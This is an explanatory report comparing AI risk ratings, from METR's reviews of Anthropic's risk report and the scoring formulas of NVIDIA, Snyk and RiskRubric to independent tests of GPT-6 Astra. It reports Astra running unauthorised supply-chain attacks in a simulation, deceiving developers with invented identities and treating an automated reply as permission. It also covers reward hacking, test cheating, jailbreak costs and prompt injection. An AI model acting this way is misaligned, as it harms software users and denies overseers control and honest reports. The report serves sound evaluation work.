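Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Their only source was the internal report. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

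A reviewer can accept a rating and still reject the argument for it. METR had done much the same with the February rating for automated research, which Anthropic had based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such agreement is mildly reassuring because it means that another group of experts, starting from the same document, would have chosen a similar label. It does not confirm that the monitors work as Anthropic describes or that the incident searches were complete, since METR could not check either from the report.

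Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the misalignment review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. The veto seems to have done no harm here, but it means that readers see only the reviews the company allows. If a company commissioned five reviews and blocked the two that disagreed with it, the public would see only the three that agreed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and it did let METR publish doubts about its methods.

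METR agreed to this review before Anthropic published a post called *An update on independent evaluators*. The post describes much more access to information than Jurkovic and colleagues had, and they expect different terms in future. METR already has more access under its agreement with Anthropic about the four break-ins. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. An outside investigator with that access could test both the September account of the models' motives and the claim that there were only four incidents.

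### METR's review of the rating for automated research

The November review shows what deeper access can add. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had said that they had not.

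These positions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement still affects when Anthropic needs stronger protections. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) reports that Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, and to have made its models harder to steal, by the time its AI is helping it make two years of progress in one. If the models crossed that threshold in July, Anthropic needed those protections then, even though the risk label was the same.

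On the same day, METR published a longer study of the pace of Anthropic's research, after an 11-week investigation using internal test scores and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

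A rough calculation shows why METR would say "plausible" and not "certain". At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, somewhat short of double. The bottom and top of the interval give 1.4 and about 2.4, so the doubling threshold lies well within the range.

The comparison is imperfect in both directions. Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI before October 2025, so the increase over an unaided pace must be larger than these figures suggest. But the study runs to October 2026 and includes two internal models that Anthropic finished after July, when AI was probably contributing more than it had in the summer. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, she said the company appeared to have already crossed its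 threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Outsiders could not have made this estimate as well using only released models. thezvi thinks the internal models defeat the argument that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though he accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue this. Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with a doubling of the overall pace unless people overestimate their gains or most of the gains are in work that was not holding up research.

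Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public study, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. It also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended significantly on the missing material, which is an improvement on a veto that readers might never have known about. But METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic cut nothing from the misalignment review, but METR had seen very little beyond Anthropic's own argument.

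## Scores computed from a formula at NVIDIA, RiskRubric and Snyk

Anthropic used judgement to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and other experts could have weighed the same incidents differently. Some organisations instead compute scores from a published formula. The chip maker NVIDIA scores the hazards of its own AI products, the security company Snyk scores how easily attackers can misuse a model, and the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, grades models through a service called RiskRubric. Anyone who enters the same numbers into one of these formulas gets the same score. But people still choose the grades, weights and values for harm, and a different choice can change which of two models looks safer.

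### NVIDIA's scores for models and hazards

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how NVIDIA first gives a whole model a score from 1 to 5. The score depends on what the model is for, what it can do and how independently it acts. These are some of the attributes NVIDIA uses:

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Only answers requests |
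| 2 | Finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | – | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval |

The model gets the highest of its three scores. A program that translates hotel reviews on request scores 1, but it scores 5 as an agent that publishes its translations without asking anyone. A score of 5 requires an independent committee to approve a detailed risk assessment. A score of 4 requires the head of the business unit to approve it, and a score of 1 or 2 only requires the engineers to document their test results.

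This score measures risk before most safeguards are applied. The vision software in a self-driving car, for example, stays at 3 even if it never makes a mistake. NVIDIA can lower a score by restricting use, such as by testing a model under defined conditions and technically preventing its use outside them. NVIDIA mainly uses the score to decide how much oversight a project gets. The score can't be used to rank the models in the earlier sections, because NVIDIA would give every frontier model a 5. The company said in 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models.

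For each hazard of a product, NVIDIA then computes a separate score:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Component | Grades |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
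| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 and the highest is 64. NVIDIA calls the first bracket severity and the second observability.

The definition of severity is odd because it covers how long harm lasts and how fast it begins, but not how much harm there is. An agent that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's photographs gets the maximum severity of 4, while a disease that spreads gradually and kills thousands of people gets at most 2.5.

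In a sample entry in NVIDIA's template for recording the results, three safeguards reduce the risk of disinformation from 49 to 5. A filter blocks toxic prompts, a limit on requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. No combination of grades gives 49, so the entry probably contains an error. The nearest possible score is 48, which could come from a frequent, intermittent hazard that begins instantly and is latent and random (4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2)). Reducing the score to 5 requires something like 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2).

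The filter accounts for most of the reduction in this calculation, since it has to lower the frequency from the highest grade to the lowest. With these three safeguards, the score cannot fall from 48 to 5 unless the frequency falls that far. The entry is only an illustration, but a real one would raise the same problem, because the framework does not specify how many bad prompts a filter must stop to get the lowest frequency grade.

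### Why multiplying grades misleads

NVIDIA's frequency grades form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, because the numbers only stand in for words. A "high" frequency hazard may happen a thousand times as often as a "low" frequency one, but in NVIDIA's formula it counts only twice as much.

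Safety engineers have argued about this for years with risk matrices, tables that turn a grade for frequency and a grade for severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can give two very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller risk higher. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

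Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks, graded under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency grade. The small leak is rated medium overall because the severity of each spill is negligible, while the large leak is rated high. But the small leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

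The same thing can happen with NVIDIA's formula. In this invented example, a shopping assistant often quotes a wrong price for a short time, and an agent occasionally wipes a company's database.

| | Wrong prices | Wiped database |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 100,000 | 1 |
| Frequency grade | High (4) | Low (2) |
| Severity | Transient and gradual (1) | Permanent and instantaneous (4) |
| Observability | Easy to detect and localised (1) | Easy to detect and localised (1) |
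| NVIDIA score | 4 | 8 |
| Loss per event | $100 | $1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $1 million |

The wiped database scores twice as high as the wrong prices but causes a tenth of the loss. The result also depends on how NVIDIA numbers its grades. Numbering the four frequency grades 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would keep them in the same order, but the wrong prices would then score 1,000 and the wiped database 40.

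A company might still reasonably deal with the database first, since one large loss could ruin the company and many small ones might not. But that would require a judgment about which losses matter most, which the formula does not include.

Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact number for a hazard gives little insight. They want to compare risks across models and types of harm so that engineers can make better trade-offs. That aim is sensible, but multiplied grades are least reliable for comparisons. NVIDIA's 1-to-5 score for whole models is mathematically sounder because it takes the highest grade, which depends only on how the grades are ordered. But it assumes that a 3 for use is as serious as a 3 for autonomy.

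Observability causes a further problem. Discussing an older engineering method that also multiplies in a factor for detection, Krisper asks whether a hazard is any less severe just because people can detect it. NVIDIA's watermark may help an investigator prove that a picture is fake, but it won't stop people who have already seen the picture from believing it. Detection does reduce harm if someone acts on it in time, for example when an alarm prompts staff to shut down an agent. But then the harm also lasts for less time, so the formula may count the same safeguard under both duration and detectability.

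Krisper would replace grades with estimated ranges of real probabilities and losses, and combine them by running simulations. This avoids false arithmetic on grades, though for AI the ranges can be enormous, like Anthropic's for new biological weapons. A range that wide is awkward to use but, unlike a score of 48, it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### NVIDIA in a study of twelve safety frameworks

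*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, and NVIDIA scored 16%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

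Stelling and colleagues call NVIDIA's hazard formula sophisticated, but they could not tell how NVIDIA sets the grades that go into it. The formula also seems unconnected to any account of how a particular harm would come about. They gave NVIDIA 0% on whether it precisely defines its method for modelling risks. They recommend that NVIDIA describe the steps that lead to each harm, use those steps to set the grades, and publish the results.

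This criticism is fair, because two engineers could use the same formula and get very different scores if one rated disinformation "rapid" and the other "gradual". A worked scenario would give them something to check their grades against. NVIDIA's framework also doesn't set a hazard score above which the company would cancel a product. This omission is common, as none of the twelve companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity.

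The study also has weaknesses. In their summary for NVIDIA, Stelling and colleagues list a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and a lack of risk modelling as a weakness. They assessed only what companies promise in their policies, so a company with good practices but a policy with little detail would score badly. They disclose that they helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Their percentages are weighted averages of grades that people chose, so the difference between NVIDIA's 16% and the median of 18% means little. Unlike NVIDIA, though, they publish the reasons for each of their 780 grades, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

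### Snyk's score for each kind of attack

Snyk also multiplies likelihood by harm, but it measures the likelihood. According to Snyk's *Risk intelligence*, the company picks a goal an attacker might have, such as extracting personal data or making the model run a command. It attacks the model many times and records how often the attacks succeed. It multiplies this success rate by the impact, a value for the harm a successful attack would do. Snyk sets one impact value for each goal and uses it for every model.

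Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and lower is better. Scores under 250 are low, 250–499 medium, 500–749 high, and 750 or more critical. Suppose the score is 1,000 times the attack's success rate times its impact, with impact measured from 0 to 1. An attack that works 90% of the time with an impact of 0.3 would score 270, and so would one that works 30% of the time with an impact of 0.9. An attack with an impact below 0.5 would never reach the high band, however often it worked. Snyk intends this, and gives the example of a model that reveals which model it is.

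Multiplying by a success rate makes sense because it is a real quantity. It is less clear that multiplying by impact does, because the documentation gives no unit for it, such as dollars lost. Snyk claims that a score of 600 represents the same amount of risk wherever it appears. That is true only if an impact of 0.8 is twice as bad as one of 0.4, even for goals as different as stealing passwords and producing hateful text.

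Comparing two models on the same goal is safer, because the impact value is the same for both. If one model scores 600 and the other 300, the attack works twice as often on the first, whatever impact value Snyk chose. A buyer can work out this ratio even though Snyk does not publish the success rates.

An attack can score low and still be a serious danger when the attacker is patient. An attack that has the maximum impact and succeeds once in 20 tries scores only 50, but an attacker who can try 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), assuming the tries are independent. OpenAI's cyber range, where a single success is enough to pass, is a better guide to the risk from such an attacker. Snyk's rate is more useful for estimating how many casual attacks will succeed out of a large number.

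Snyk tests models with a basic defence, standing instructions to resist attacks, except when testing for bias, where there is no attacker. Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) says that the scores therefore reflect attacks that would work in real use. This is more realistic than testing an unprotected model, but a customer with better filters will face fewer successful attacks than the score implies. Other AI models judge whether each attack succeeded, so their mistakes also affect the score.

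Snyk gives all versions of a model variant the same score. If it has not tested a variant, it uses the score of a tested model from the same family and notes this. But related models can behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did when Anthropic simulated its worst break-in.

Snyk also combines the scores for individual goals into scores for broader categories. One very bad result raises the category's score, though not to the level of that result. This is a reasonable compromise, but the documentation does not give the rule, so an outsider can't reproduce a category score from the goal scores.

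Snyk says that a score of 600 means the same this month as last month, and that adding new models to its database doesn't change existing scores. But it also re-evaluates models as its tests evolve, so an unchanged model's score may rise because Snyk has found better attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The rating's baseline moves with technology, so the same jailbreak could get a different score a few years later.

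### RiskRubric's change of weights

RiskRubric covers more than leaderboards built from refusal tests do. When Sima (2025) introduced it in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, it had graded more than 40 models from A to F. The grading used over 1,000 prompts to test each model's reliability and over 200 attacks. Each model got separate marks for six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A weighted average of these marks gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

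In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced new weights for RiskRubric. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explains that the reputation pillar had mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Its replacement, "excessive agency", measures whether a model or agent stays within its permitted scope. The table shows the weights and the marks of two invented models.

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Model A | Model B |
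|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 70 | 75 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 70 | 75 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 70 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 70 | 75 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 70 | 75 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Excessive agency | 0% | 16% | 30 | 80 |
| **Score with old weights** | | | **76.5** | **73.0** |
| **Score with new weights** | | | **67.6** | **74.8** |

Under the old weights, Model A gets 22.5 points for security, 5 for reputation and 49 for the four pillars on which it scored 70. Under the new weights, it gets 18 for security, 4.8 for agency and 44.8 for the other four. It goes from 3.5 points ahead of Model B to 7.2 points behind, although neither model has changed.

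Most of this 10.7-point swing comes from the new pillar, agency, for which Model B earns 8 points more than Model A. Dropping reputation reduces Model A's lead by another 2 points, and the smaller weight for security takes off 1 more. The changes to the other weights add 0.3 back.

The new ranking is probably better for someone who wants to run an agent, since Model A often exceeds its permissions. Someone who only wants a model to summarise documents might still prefer Model A for its resistance to attack, so the reversal does not make either set of weights wrong. Model A's fall from 76.5 to 67.6 should not be read as a sign that it has become more dangerous, and scores from 2025 should not be compared with those computed under the new method. RiskRubric will require every score to come with its method version, which should help careful readers avoid these mistakes.

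A weighted average also lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness. A model that got 0 for excessive agency and 100 for everything else would score 84 under the new weights, well above either model in the table. NVIDIA's highest-grade rule avoids this, but it treats a model with one serious problem like a model with several. A buyer of RiskRubric's scores can get similar protection by setting a minimum score for each pillar that matters.

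The weights alone do not show how much each pillar influences the ranking, because that also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. Suppose all models scored between 85 and 90 for privacy and between 10 and 90 for agency. Both pillars have a weight of 16%, but privacy could separate two models by at most 0.8 points overall, and agency by up to 12.8. Agency would therefore affect the ranking much more than privacy.

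### What the confidence index adds

RiskRubric originally relied on a single testing engine, or "scanner". Under the new system, several organisations run their own scanners, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, while the Alliance controls the method. Each score has a confidence index that depends on how many different scanners contributed to it. Catteddu planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

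The index is useful because two models can have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. A score of 75 from one scanner may reflect a quirk of that scanner, which is less likely if three scanners give the model about 75. Scanners must also keep their raw results for audit, produce stable scores in repeated tests, and disclose when they are scoring a product of their own organisation or an affiliate. Disclosure is a weaker rule than a ban, but it lets readers discount such scores.

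The number of scanners does not show whether they agree. Scores of 74, 75 and 76 from three scanners are much better evidence than scores of 50, 75 and 100, but the average and the number of scanners are the same. Publishing the spread of the scores alongside the index would fix this. Scanners that agree could still be wrong, because they all measure the same indicators and would all miss a danger that those indicators leave out. The index also does not test whether the weights are right. Even if three scanners confirmed every mark in the table above, Models A and B would still change places when the weights changed.

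### A model's score and the system's risk

All three organisations accept that a model's score does not measure the risk of a product built with it. Snyk makes the point most directly, saying in its August announcement that risk lies in the combination of a model, its tools and its skills. NVIDIA does not consider a downloadable model file a system, because it has no interface and nothing to run it. NVIDIA adds that it has fewer ways to reduce the risk of such a file, since the customer controls everything around it.

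Suppose a company's agent reads incoming emails, attackers hide instructions in 1,000 of them a year, and the model follows those instructions 20% of the time. If the agent can only write summaries, the 200 bad summaries might cost $10 each, or $2,000 in total. If an agent using the same model, with the same score, can delete company archives, each successful attack might cost $50,000, or $10 million in total.

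A system with a worse model can be safer if it has better safeguards. Suppose another company uses a model that follows the hidden instructions 40% of the time, but a person must approve every deletion and refuses 95% of the malicious ones. The model attempts 400 malicious deletions and 20 get through, so the company loses $1 million, a tenth of what the first company loses with the better model. Snyk says no model reliably resists hidden instructions, and advises customers to assume that attackers can take over the model and to limit what it can reach.

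Snyk is less clear about whether its score accounts for the deployment context. Snyk says in its August announcement that it builds this context into the impact, but in its documentation the impact is the same for every model and depends only on the attacker's goal. Both can be true in a limited sense, because a customer can look up the goals that matter for a coding agent and ignore the rest. But a fixed impact for "destroying data files" can't reflect whether a particular customer has backups.

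RiskRubric is extending its ratings beyond models to whole agents and to MCP servers, which are programs that give models access to outside tools and data. It will test agents on complete tasks and adjust its scoring for each type of service. Catteddu argues that testing only the model misses much of what attackers can target. The extension is an improvement because a fault may appear only when the parts work together. An agent's score still doesn't measure the risk when a buyer gives the agent more permissions than it had in the test.

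*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that starts with likelihood times impact and adjusts it for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and the risk left after safeguards. Simulations then show how uncertain the result is. The method deals with several of the faults described above, but somebody has to choose a value for every adjustment. A company that already knows how often an attack succeeds, what its agent can reach and what a loss would cost can instead multiply those figures, as in the email example, and get an answer in dollars.

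## GPT-6 Astra as rated by independent testers

A published formula makes one organisation's scores repeatable, but readers who want to know how dangerous a particular model is usually have to combine results from several organisations. OpenAI's Astra is a useful example because a government institute, security companies and research groups published findings about it or its predecessor between July and December 2026. The findings seem to conflict at first. One company found that Astra cheated less than any other model it tested, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an earlier copy complete attacks that nobody had asked for in almost three out of ten runs.

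The ratings differ partly because the name covers both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and because some testers had pre-release versions. The testers also measured different parts of the risk. Some tested what the model can do, while others tested how well its safeguards hold or how it behaves when it works alone.

### Two measures of hacking ability

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The UK institute gave both models one long task, Zero Energy, in which the model has to take control of the research department's Windows systems in a simulated company network. No route for the attacker is planted in advance. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack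 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Astra scored two and a half times as high as Sol on Irregular's challenges. On the institute's test, Zero Energy, Sol scored zero and Astra scored above zero. Both results may reflect the same improvement. Irregular's challenges vary in difficulty, so a somewhat stronger model solves somewhat more of them. Zero Energy gives no partial credit, so a model that gets nine-tenths of the way through scores the same as one that fails at the start.

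The institute had expected the test to remain useful for months, but every run now succeeds, so the pass rate can't separate the strongest models. They still differ in the time and money they need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a limit of $200 per run, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have passed and at least half of GPT-6 Astra's would have failed. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gives lower figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. These are presumably for its fastest run, since both are about a third of the median.

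OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards. This difference is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of the danger from ordinary customers, but it does not affect the finding about the model's ability, because the institute had deliberately disabled the safeguards.

The simulated network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. Some Windows defences were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Most real companies also use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacks. However, better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help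 a human attacker, which Google's critical level for cybersecurity depends on.

Help Net Security calls Zero Energy hardened, yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested Astra. Both can be right if they use "hardened" to mean different sets of defences. To check OpenAI's Critical rating against either result, a reader needs a list of the protections that were running.

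### Refusals in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five evaluations. Four are its versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks.

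Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, describes 500 pairs of requests. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar topic, such as asking for a plan for a crime and asking for a historical account of one. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions to establish whether a response would help a criminal. Three AI models answer these questions, and the response's harm score is the share of questions to which most of them answer "yes". Another model counts how many harmless requests the tested model refuses.

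Scale AI publishes separate results for how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis combines the two in an average that gives more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. If the score were a simple weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 85, and a model that refused everything would score 67.

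Some of Scale AI's older results show how much a combined rating depends on the weight given to each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average harm score of 13% and refused 21% of harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly worse harm score, 16%, but refused only 7%. In a weighted average of harm avoided and harmless requests answered, o3 comes out ahead unless harm avoided gets more than about 82% of the weight. A buyer who cares only about misuse could still see from the separate scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safer choice.

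Artificial Analysis says it gives refusals extra weight because almost everyone condemns the harms it chose, and they have no legitimate use. The categories include hacking attacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This is a sensible starting point because a score is easier to interpret when people agree on what the model should have done.

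The index also leaves deception and malicious use of tools for later versions. These omissions matter for Astra because a model could refuse every request for malicious software, then publish some on its own initiative while doing another task, without losing points on the Safety Index.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so its results include the effect of any filters there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without such filters. For example, if a closed model and an otherwise identical open-weight model each refuse 85% of harmful requests, and the closed model's filter stops 80% of the rest, the closed model's refusal rate would be 97% and the open-weight model's would be 85%.

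The different treatment is right for an index of how a motivated attacker could use each model, because an attacker can leave the filters off a downloaded model. The test slightly understates the risk of open models, since an attacker could also retrain one to refuse less. But the score will be too pessimistic for a bank that plans to run an open model behind good filters of its own, and the bank can't tell from the 12-point difference in the example which model is better behaved.

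For Astra, the choice means that a Safety Index score describes OpenAI's whole service, which may treat customers differently. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests, on a broader range of subjects, from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of requests about weapons from one account looks much like such a user. If OpenAI flagged the account, the tester would measure stricter behavior than a new attacker would encounter. Repeating part of the test from new accounts would show whether this happens.

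### FAR.AI's price for getting past safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, also tests safeguards but gives the result in dollars. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. It tested four models in July 2026, with these results from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

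| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These costs can be compared as ratios because they are in dollars, whereas NVIDIA's grades have no fixed meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about five times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, and Sol was at least 245 times as expensive. The figure for Sol and Fable is only a minimum that depends on how long FAR.AI kept trying to break them, so it can't show which of the two is better protected.

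FAR.AI did not test Astra. OpenAI claims, based on its own and outside tests, that Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than Sol. If so, the same search would probably have failed to jailbreak Astra too, and Astra would have received the same rating as Sol, "more than $14,200", however much stronger its safeguards were.

The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. Of 1,000 automated attacks that FAR.AI ran on Grok 4.5, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 attacks (77%) guided by experts. A skilled attacker would therefore presumably pay less than the table suggests. Whether a search finds a jailbreak also depends on the method. In February, AISI had introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI accepts in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding no universal jailbreak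 in its tests does not certify a model as secure.

The price of a jailbreak also doesn't reflect how capable the jailbroken model is. An attacker targeting a well-protected company might do better to spend $20,000 jailbreaking a model with Astra's abilities than $58 jailbreaking a model much weaker at hacking. Neither sum is an obstacle for a criminal gang or a government. The cost of a jailbreak would have to rise with the model's capability to keep the risk constant.

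The leaderboard is more informative about AI models as a group. If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another, so any help that all four models can give costs the attacker $58, however much Astra's safeguards improve.

### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. A programming agent might, for example, change the tests so that faulty code passes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

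| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The benchmark has 25 scenarios, so each is 4% of the total. If the two Claude models always cheated in one scenario where Astra never did, that would be enough to explain the 3.3-point gap between Astra and the Claude models. Astra's first place ahead of them is therefore weak evidence that it is more honest in general. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is equivalent to more than twelve scenarios, so it is much stronger evidence.

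A model with a low cheating rate in these scenarios may still cheat more often elsewhere. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did not exist then, but the finding suggests that models may cheat more on hard security tasks than in the average scenario.

The tracker reports other hazards separately, which is useful because the ranking changes from one hazard to another. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, where attackers who had 15 tries compromised it 2.3% of the time, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest reward-hacking rate in the table above, so a buyer can't infer much about one hazard from a developer's results on another.

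Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter wants companies that host an open-weight model themselves to know whether it behaves reasonably by default, whereas the Safety Index focuses on attackers. A company running an agent on its own files has more reason to look at Gray Swan's rates, because it mainly worries about what the agent does when nobody asks it to cause harm.

### The institute's simulated supply-chain attacks

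The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra for that kind of harm before its release. It gave the model a security task in a simulation and watched whether it would attack software outside the task's scope. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install in order to reach their computers. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

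In some elaborate attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. None of the attacks affected real systems, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's classifiers, which filter for dangerous hacking.

The difference between Astra and Sol is probably real, but the rates are rough. They are consistent with 14 completed attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. With so few runs, Astra's true rate in this simulation could be from about 18% to 43%, and Sol's from about 2% to 17%.

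A rate of completed attacks also depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If Sol had started an attack in 30% of its runs and succeeded in a fifth of those, it would have completed attacks in about 6% of runs despite being as willing as Astra. But the institute saw several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often from Astra than from the older models, so Astra seems to have been more willing as well as more skilled.

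However, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks. The institute then rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated targets elsewhere on the internet, which is harder to excuse because the instructions now excluded those targets.

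The institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and acted more boldly or more cautiously as a result. Such signs are hard to hide. In April, AISI described how an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

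### How the rates can all be true

OpenAI's own test of a similar fault produced the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

| Tester | Version of Astra | What counted | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
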